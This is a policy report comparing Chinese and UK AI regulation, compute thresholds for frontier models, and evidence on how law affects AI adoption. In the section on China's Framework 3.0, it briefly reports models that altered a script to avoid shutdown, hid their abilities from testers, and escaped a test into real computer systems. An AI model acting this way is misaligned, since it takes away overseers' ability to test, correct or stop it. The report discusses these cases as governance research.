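The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. The policy aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its target is for the adoption rate of AI agents, new smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

These targets are hard to check because the policy does not specify whether the rate refers to people, companies or devices. If a factory counted as an adopter once a manager had tried a chatbot, China could reach 70% with little effect on output. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that a vice minister of industry claimed in August 2026 that Chinese manufacturers had largely integrated AI into every stage of their work, from research to maintenance. The claim does not show how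 much manufacturers gain from using AI.

China's AI Plus policy is an instruction to ministries and local governments, whereas Japan's promotional policy is based on an act of parliament. The State Council can revise AI Plus's targets without a vote, but the policy does not change companies' legal duties.

### Registration, assessment, content and labels

Those duties come from separate regulations. The most important are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes them as China's first regulation specific to generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads enforcement of AI rules, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*.

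A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. For the assessment, the company checks samples of its training data and puts thousands of questions to the model. The technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

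Many of the forbidden answers are political. A service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state. Other prohibitions, such as those on discrimination and promoting terrorism, resemble rules elsewhere. If the chatbot produces illegal content after launch, the company must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. They put a visible or audible label on material that could mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata, which helps platforms recognise the material when somebody uploads it.

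China also has rules for particular uses of AI. A regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14, according to the AI Safety in China newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

### Which Chinese rules reach a model before release

A model undergoes the security assessment before release only if its developer plans to offer it to the public. The Interim Measures exempt companies and laboratories that develop or use generative AI without offering it to people in China. A developer could therefore train a model more capable than any on sale, without registering the model, and use it in-house to design its successor. The labelling rules apply only to services and the platforms that carry their output. The content rules also apply to services, though the tests before launch influence how developers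 train their models.

If the triage firm sold its tool to a Chinese hospital for use only by nurses, the Interim Measures would probably not cover the tool, because the public could not use it. Laws on medical devices and personal data could still apply. If the firm instead offered the public a symptom checker built on a registered model, the firm would normally go through a simpler local registration, which spares companies that build on others' models much of the work of a full assessment.

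Ethics rules can apply earlier, while researchers are still developing a system. CMS lists two kinds of AI project that need extra review: systems that can mobilise the public or guide its thinking, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve danger or threats to health. Both the institution's own ethics committee and outside experts must review these projects. The list is based on a system's influence and intended setting, so a developer may have to seek review because its model could sway opinion, even though the more serious danger is that the model could help somebody build a weapon.

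### Framework 3.0 and the 2026 standards

China's most detailed official text on frontier risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is voluntary. TC260, a national standards committee, published this third version of the framework on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns that AI shows signs of improving itself and may develop beyond people's ability to predict or control it. It describes models that altered a script to avoid being shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and entered real computer systems.

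The framework gives guidance on both developing and using models. It proposes grading risk by a system's purpose, level of intelligence and scale of use, which combines use-based and model-based approaches to regulation. It also recommends sandboxes and further work on common principles for catastrophic risks, but it calls innovation the first priority.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told an interviewer that regulators could still judge companies against the framework when supervising them, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous version could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. If the CAC began asking about self-copying or weapons during security assessments, developers would have a strong reason to test for them. At present, a company does not break the law merely by ignoring the framework's advice.

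China's other regulatory work from 2026 is narrower. A draft standard published in July would grade the security risks of AI applications, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). That month the authorities also began building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) links the benchmark to concerns about data leaks and false answers. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, has a clause on AI that puts no new binding duties on developers.

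Observers disagree about how seriously China's leaders take the risk of losing control of AI. President Xi Jinping mentioned this risk in a speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, apparently for the first time. But DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that it is unclear whether the leadership worries about the same problem as Western alignment researchers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that regulators still focused on information security and political content.

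Framework 3.0, published after that conference, shows that official experts treat loss of control as a real danger, but China has not yet made their advice mandatory. Asia Society also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as something regulators require rather than as a research priority of their own. These laboratories are therefore unlikely to do much expensive testing just because a voluntary document recommends it.

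### Export controls on AI technology

China has recently gone further in controlling technology exports. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposed on 16 October to add 23 AI technologies to its export control list, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The consultation closed on 15 November. Companies must already register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad, giving the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price.

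The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would put AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities on the restricted list, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, published by ifeng (2026). The ministry said that criminals or hostile groups could use malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure, and that it wanted AI to remain under human control.

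These rules apply to the underlying technology, whereas the Interim Measures apply to it only when it is used in a service offered to the public. But whether these rules apply depends on where the technology is going. A developer could still build the same code generator and use it inside China, unless another law forbade it.

The draft also would not affect most foreign customers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that people abroad could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

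Automatic licences help Chinese companies spread their models, but they are poorly suited to catching a dangerous model before its open release, which is irreversible.

### Plans for a general AI law

China may eventually bring these rules together. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, promised to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The commission also wants laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, with safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. Several groups of Chinese scholars have published model laws, but the government has not published a bill, so it is too early to tell whether a general law would impose duties on frontier developers.

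### Sector regulators and sandboxes in the UK

The UK government chose to regulate uses of AI several years before it began testing frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the policy through a 2021 strategy and a 2022 paper, which argued that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Existing regulators were to follow common principles and keep intervention light, preferring guidance to new duties.

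If a British hospital bought the triage tool, the medicines regulator would decide whether it was a medical device, and the data protection regulator could investigate how the firm handled patients' records. These regulators already know their sectors. But the 2021 strategy said that regulators might contradict one another or impose overlapping duties. Four regulators had set up a forum in 2020 to coordinate their work on digital services.

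In October 2025 the government also consulted on a proposed sandbox, the "AI Growth Lab", where firms could test products while officials temporarily changed or suspended particular regulations. It suggested starting in areas such as healthcare, transport and professional services, and said it would not relax protections for safety, fundamental rights or workers. The medicines regulator already runs a smaller scheme, AI Airlock, in which it works with makers of AI medical devices to find out what evidence they need.

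A sandbox could help the triage firm if a rule assumed that software never changes after approval. The firm could update its tool under supervision while the regulator learned whether the rule was still necessary. The Growth Lab would do little about frontier risks, because it is meant for products in particular sectors, not the training of the models those products use.

### The AI Security Institute

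The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers give its researchers access by agreement, sometimes before release. The institute reports its findings to the developer and advises the government, but it cannot order changes.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's expertise but says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. A company could launch a model despite the institute's warning.

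Voluntary access does have an advantage, since a company may show more unfinished work to researchers who can't fine it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Parliament could protect that relationship by giving enforcement powers to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to do the testing. Developers would still know that a bad result might reach the regulator, but they could no longer refuse the test.

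### What became of the frontier bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the new government said in that July's King's Speech that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that the government had yet to act, and in November 2026 the Commons committee reported that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier safety.

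In October, ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government announced a package of AI security measures that month, including changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. The package did not include the promised framework, which the committee found missing five weeks later.

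The committee lists ten gaps. For example, the UK has no agreed limit on acceptable risk, no mandatory incident reporting, no power to halt a deployment, and too few controls on models that companies use in-house. The committee wants targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people whom AI harms, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It argues that these measures would also help adoption, because people won't use AI widely unless they trust it.

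### Frontier rules beside rules on use

Ritchie and colleagues propose keeping the sector regulators and adding a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. The new regulator would work from principles. For example, the law might require a developer to keep the risk of theft low but let the company choose the locks and software. They also propose updating the law on discrimination, copyright and AI agents. The new regulator would complement the sector regulators, which see only the products in their own fields. A bank regulator can check how a lender uses a model but has no reason to inspect a model that no bank has bought.

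The UK has limited influence over AI companies because it lacks America's direct hold over them, the EU's large market, and China's economic weight. If a strict British rule led a developer to withhold its model from Britain, British users would lose its benefits, but the global risk would hardly change because the company would continue to train and sell the model elsewhere.

This argument works against some rules but not others. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in profit from British customers. If a British rule delayed its worldwide launch at a cost of $700 million, the company would be better off leaving. If the rule required $20 million of tests and reports, the company would stay, and the government would gain information it can now only request. Britain also has more power over Google DeepMind than over other developers because the company is based in London, though its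 American parent could move some work abroad.

### What each government can compel

The table compares the two governments' powers over a frontier developer in early December 2026.

| | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a model was trained | Required on inspection if the model runs a public service | Only under other laws, such as data protection |
| Undergo tests before launch | Required for most public chatbots, mainly on content | By agreement with AISI |
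| Stop a dangerous release | Officials can block or suspend public services | No power specific to frontier models |
| Limit models used only in-house | Ethics review of some projects | No specific power |
| Control release of weights abroad | Registration now; automatic licences proposed for open release | No power specific to frontier models |

China can compel developers to do far more than the United Kingdom can, but its powers are strongest over models that the public uses. Officials could keep a chatbot off the market because it answered questions about banned political subjects. They might also block one that explained how to make a virus, since the Interim Measures forbid illegal content, but no published rule specifies how thoroughly developers must check whether a model can do this.

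Chinese officials can also influence companies informally. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that in July the authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A large Chinese company would find it hard to ignore such a request, even without a specific law behind it.

The UK can apply its general laws to a frontier developer when they cover its conduct. The data protection regulator, for example, can demand information and, for serious misuse of personal data, fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It could act if a developer trained a model unlawfully on patients' records. But if the developer had handled the records properly and the model learned to break into hospital networks, the regulator would have no comparable power to keep it off the market.

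## Whether law can separate frontier systems from applied ones

A British law on frontier AI would have to specify which developers it covered. The EU, South Korea, California and New York have already faced this problem, as have the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress, and all rely partly on training compute. Compute separates the companies that train the largest models from the hospitals and shops that use them, but it is much less reliable for separating dangerous models from harmless ones.

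### Thresholds in four laws and one bill

| Law | Training compute | Further tests | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Developer can contest the classification; Commission can add other models | Commission, up or down |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights | Government, by amending the decree |
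| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over three years, for the heavier duties | Under Secretary of Commerce, up only |

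In the EU, under Article 51 as published by the European Commission, crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer can contest this presumption. In the American texts, by contrast, any general-purpose model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model, even if it can do nothing dangerous.

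The American texts share much of their wording. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives bill use the same phrase. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. The original version of the New York act also required a training cost above $100 million, but legislators dropped that test to match California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

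Summaries of the Korean decree differ slightly on the compute threshold. The International Trade Administration describes it as more than 10^26 FLOP, while Cooley describes it as "at least" that amount. The difference would matter only for a model at exactly 10^26 FLOP.

California's law also sets criteria for revising its definition. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and developers can apply it before training, but outsiders have trouble verifying the result.

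### How to estimate training compute

A language model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction from each token, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The usual estimate is therefore:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

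Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, the model's developer would have the duties for systemic risk unless it successfully contested them. The model would be below the thresholds in South Korea, California and New York. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below all the thresholds in the table.

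Some models are "sparse", meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, its training would take about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would fall below the EU's threshold too. A parameter count like Russia's would not distinguish the dense version from the sparse one. The amount of training text also varies greatly. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

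Most firms that apply AI are far below these figures. Suppose the firm behind the triage tool fine-tuned the dense 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of hospital records. This would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, one twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. The EU would treat the firm as a model developer only if it used more than a third of that original compute, so even a large error in the firm's estimate would not put it over the threshold.

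Outsiders find it much harder to classify a model that is close to a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its parameter count and the size of its dataset. When developers don't publish such details, Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

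Governments can also be unsure which models meet a compute threshold. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model anywhere met South Korea's. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released seven months earlier, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times that threshold. Regulators need the power to inspect training records, because outsiders would find it hard to catch a developer that wrongly reports a figure just under the limit.

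### What training compute leaves out

A model can work longer on a hard problem by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Producing each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 30-billion-parameter model uses about 6 × 10^13 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 6 × 10^16 to write a million. With a million tokens, the model might find a flaw in a hospital's network that it would miss with 1,000. Its training compute is the same in both cases.

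Later training can also make a model far more capable. The American texts count the computation used for this training toward the threshold, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the combined total passes the threshold. This rule addresses part of the problem Ball saw in the first reasoning models.

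But the rule works less well when two companies share the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Neither company has done so alone, so each could argue that the law does not cover it.

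Distillation creates a bigger gap, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and give it much of the large model's skill for far less compute. The American definitions do not mention the compute that went into the large model. Technology's Legal Edge reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a smaller variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. That determines whether the basic duties apply to the small model, but not whether it poses systemic risk.

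Other companies can connect a model to a web browser, let it run code, or set many copies to work together, all without adding to its training compute. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is the software people build around a model). The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, a power that officials would not have under California's law or the FRONTIER Act.

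A fixed threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before.

California's legislators knew their threshold could become outdated. They wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

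### How many models will pass each threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

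The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148). The number of models each law covers may differ from these forecasts, because some developers will never offer their models in the EU, for example, and companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

In its latest detailed count, which runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had numerical estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI called the Opus figure speculative. To reach the median forecast for models above 10^25, developers would have to release another 132 in three and a half years, or about 38 a year. They had released about 14 a year since GPT-4. That acceleration is plausible if compute keeps growing, but the count is too old to show whether it has happened.

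Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its slow scenario gave about 10 models and its fast scenario about 80. It counts a model and its later-trained variants as one, so a regulator that counted each variant separately would have more models to supervise.

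Both forecasts contradict a common criticism of South Korea's law, which sets a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* predicted that "very few models will ever meet" it. Few models met the threshold when South Korea chose it, but dozens probably will before long.

The growth is a practical problem for regulators. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, so 165 models would mean more than four for each person. Regulators could instead use a threshold that rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But if a rival kept its training run secret, a developer might not be able to tell whether the law applied to its own model. A regulator could solve this by publishing a fixed threshold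 each January.

A rising threshold would keep the regulator's work manageable, but the models it exempts may not be less dangerous. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a virus, it does not become safer when another company trains one with 10^27. A threshold that rises with the frontier makes sense for learning about new capabilities. For dangers that people already understand, regulators should raise it only when they have evidence that the newly exempt models are safe enough, or that society has better defences.

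### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The case for regulating only the frontier is stronger if other models stay well behind it. The comparison with open-weight models matters most, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

On Epoch AI's overall index, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at about three months. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

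Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a delay of about four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models for public tests, even by accident, so private tests may give a better idea of how a model handles new problems. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single public index, found that the delay fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 months in mid-2026.

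Models some months behind the frontier can already help attackers. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Delaying the release of a closed frontier model can give defenders a few months to prepare, but a law that stops regulating a capability once more advanced models exceed it would miss attacks like these.

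A lower price lets more people use an AI model, including criminals, but it does not show that the model took less compute to train. Epoch AI described DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Better chips, more efficient software or a smaller profit margin can all reduce the price. The 400-billion-parameter model would still have taken 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train if its developer gave it away. Lawmakers therefore shouldn't lower a compute threshold just because prices have fallen. They would need evidence that developers can now reach a dangerous capability with less training compute.

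### Compute compared with other tests for coverage

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before they start | Distilled models, longer reasoning and added tools | Low for developers; outsiders need access to records |
| Capability | Dangerous skills in models of any size | Skills that nobody tests for or that a model hides | High, because experts must keep designing new tests |
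| Revenue | Companies that can afford to comply | Well-funded laboratories with few sales | Low, because companies already keep accounts |
| AI spending | Laboratories that invest heavily before they sell anything | Cheap new training methods | Moderate, because accountants must decide what counts |
| Number of users | Models whose faults affect many people | In-house models and misuse by a few skilled people | Low for online services; very high for downloaded models |

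Capability tests come closest to measuring danger. They can also be affordable once designed. Epoch AI's six Firefox attacks cost about $6,000 in total, excluding the researchers' time. But developers can't know the results before they train a model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that developers could escape a purely capability-based rule by not looking for problems. Regulators can prevent this by requiring tests of every model above a compute threshold. The capability-based definitions in the bills to ban superintelligence are harder to apply, because nobody has yet tested a system of that kind.

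The EU is trying to develop better ways to classify models. *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025), from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes six expert reports on subjects including compute thresholds and ways of categorising models. The Commission used this work when writing its guidelines.

Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue test can be slow to cover a fast-growing company. California and New York use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would avoid the heavier duties until 2028. The FRONTIER Act would cover such a company much sooner because it would recalculate revenue and spending each month over the preceding 36 months. All three texts include the revenue of affiliated companies, which prevents a large company from escaping its duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

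Supporters of entity-based rules prefer a spending test because it shows which companies are trying to reach the frontier. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, says that basing the test on research and development investment spares smaller innovators. But the bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company just below the $1 billion threshold could take on new duties by spending more on safety. Congress could fix this by excluding those costs.

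Spending and compute tests also cover increasingly different sets of models as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run that costs $100 million today costs $25 million in four years. A compute threshold would still cover it, but New York's abandoned cost test would not. Each year, the compute threshold would apply to smaller companies, while the cost test would exempt more capable models.

The number of users is a useful test for harms that grow with a model's reach, such as bad medical advice. South Korea sensibly uses one million daily users as one criterion for which foreign companies need a local representative. User numbers are a poor test for catastrophic misuse, since a single customer could use a model to make a weapon.

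Combining these criteria works better than using any one alone. A law can use compute to decide which models developers must test, and the test results to decide how strong the safeguards should be. It can then use revenue or spending to spare small companies some of the paperwork, but it should not exempt them from fixing a dangerous model, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large one's.

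### Evidence that a threshold works

A regulator can check a threshold by testing models on both sides of it. Suppose evaluators test 200 models for dangerous skills, 40 above the threshold and 160 below, and find 12 dangerous models above it and three below. The threshold then covers 12 of the 15 dangerous models, or 80%, along with 28 models that showed no such skills. If it covered only half of the dangerous models the following year, legislators would need to change it or add another test, even if every company had obeyed the law.

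To calculate that share, regulators would have to test models above the threshold and a sample of those below it, including distilled models and models with tools attached. They should also look for developers whose reported compute falls just short of the threshold. A few such cases could be chance, but a large cluster would suggest that developers were designing their training runs to avoid the law.

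The effect on applied AI is easier to observe. A good threshold should almost never cover firms like the supplier of the triage tool. The threshold would be too low if many such firms had to register as frontier developers, and too hard to understand if many paid lawyers to find out whether they had to.

Incident reports can add evidence, but serious incidents are rare, and the state laws exclude most of those that hurt nobody. California encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. Requiring these reports would help the state learn what its threshold misses. New York's regulator can recommend changes to the law in its yearly reports, which begin in 2028.

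*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises governments to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as the number. It would be time to replace compute if tests repeatedly found the same dangerous skills in models far below the threshold as in those above it. Lowering the threshold enough to catch all of those models could bring thousands of ordinary developers under frontier rules, so a capability test would be the better choice despite its cost.

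## What frontier rules and enabling laws do to AI adoption

A well-chosen compute threshold leaves nearly every business outside frontier rules, but those rules could still affect firms that only use AI if developers respond by releasing models later or charging more for them. Opponents of frontier rules argue that these delays and higher prices slow adoption. Supporters of enabling laws argue that sandboxes, subsidies and legal certainty speed it up. Few researchers have tested either claim directly, so the best evidence comes from older laws on finance and privacy and from surveys of companies.

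### How many businesses use AI

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. The US figure was 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Census Bureau data on the consultancy Kent Applied's page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Japan's communications ministry gives a much higher figure, 86.4% for 2025, in a white paper summarised in MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026). South Korea's broadest official figure comes from a 2023 government survey, which found that about 28% of businesses had adopted AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *3 out of 10 Companies Use AI... 70% Use Cloud Services*.

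| | Share of businesses | What counts as using AI | Businesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | 20% | Any of eight listed technologies, such as text mining or image recognition | 157,000 firms with at least 10 employees |
| United States, autumn 2026 | 24.6% | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 200,000 employers of all sizes in each round |
| Japan, 2025 | 86.4% | Generative AI | Companies |
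| South Korea, 2023 | 28% | AI technologies or services | Firms with at least 10 employees |

The four countries can't be reliably ranked from this table, because measured adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked only whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". When it asked instead about use in "any of its business functions", measured use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared the US and EU on the most similar question in their surveys and found that 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms used AI in production in early 2025.

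Japanese figures vary even more. The Finance Ministry found that 75% of companies use AI (HRD's *AI use at Japanese companies surges*). In a private survey of 10,312 businesses in March 2026, 34.5% used generative AI (Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers* (2026)). In a Reuters survey that August, only 16% of companies had deployed AI across their operations, but about 60% used it in some parts of the company (Allwork.Space's *Poll Finds Japan’s AI Ambitions Outpace Corporate Adoption* (2026)). South Korea's ministry for small businesses found that just 0.1% of small and medium-sized manufacturers had adopted AI (The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1 in 1,000 Small Manufacturers Have Adopted AI in Production Sites*).

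Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a carmaker. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that 18% of US firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI around the end of 2025. And a firm can count as a user without gaining much. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

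### Why country differences do not show the effect of law

The AI Act does not easily explain Europe's lag in AI adoption, because countries under the Act differ far more from each other than Europe does from the United States. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 32% in the six European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. Over 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI in 2025. In Romania the share was 5.2%, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis of Eurostat data by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce.

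Bick and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in workers' AI use between Europe and America comes from differences in their workforces and companies. Software firms use more AI than hotels, large firms use more than small ones, and graduates use more than other workers. The researchers calculated what each European country's rate would be if its workforce and companies had the same make-up as America's. On average, these differences account for 55% of the gap.

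The results for individual countries fit poorly with the idea that AI law explains the rest of the adoption gap. Sweden is subject to the AI Act, yet the make-up of its workforce accounts for its whole gap with the United States. Britain has no AI statute, but its gap would be wider if its workforce resembled America's.

Management seems to matter a great deal to AI adoption. In 2023, 20% of the best-managed tenth of British firms used AI, compared with 2% of the worst-managed tenth, though all faced the same national law. Workers also use AI more when their employer encourages them to. A calculation that includes this encouragement accounts for more than 95% of the gap in AI adoption in five of the six countries, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026).

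This doesn't rule out the law as a cause, because the law may influence what employers encourage. A German manager who is unsure whether staff may paste customer records into a chatbot might tell them not to use one. The calculation would attribute the staff's lower use to a lack of encouragement, even if privacy law was the cause.

Eurostat's 2025 figures also can't show the effects of the EU's duties on general-purpose models or its high-risk duties. Eurostat collected the figures in the first quarter of that year, before the general-purpose duties began in August and long before the high-risk duties. EU adoption rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, while legislators were finishing the Act and companies were preparing for it. Part of the rise is due to Eurostat adding an eighth technology to its list in 2025.

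American adoption also grew quickly after California's frontier law took effect in January 2026. Between January and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October the actual share was slightly above that range, even though the government had forced two leading models off the market in June. The two measures might have slowed adoption, but they didn't stop it from rising quickly.

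Japan's rise in AI adoption is equally weak evidence that enabling laws increase it. The white paper's figure for adoption by companies rose from 55.2% to 86.4% in a year, and the Diet passed the promotional Act during that year. But companies in countries without such an Act were also adopting AI quickly.

### What sandboxes have achieved

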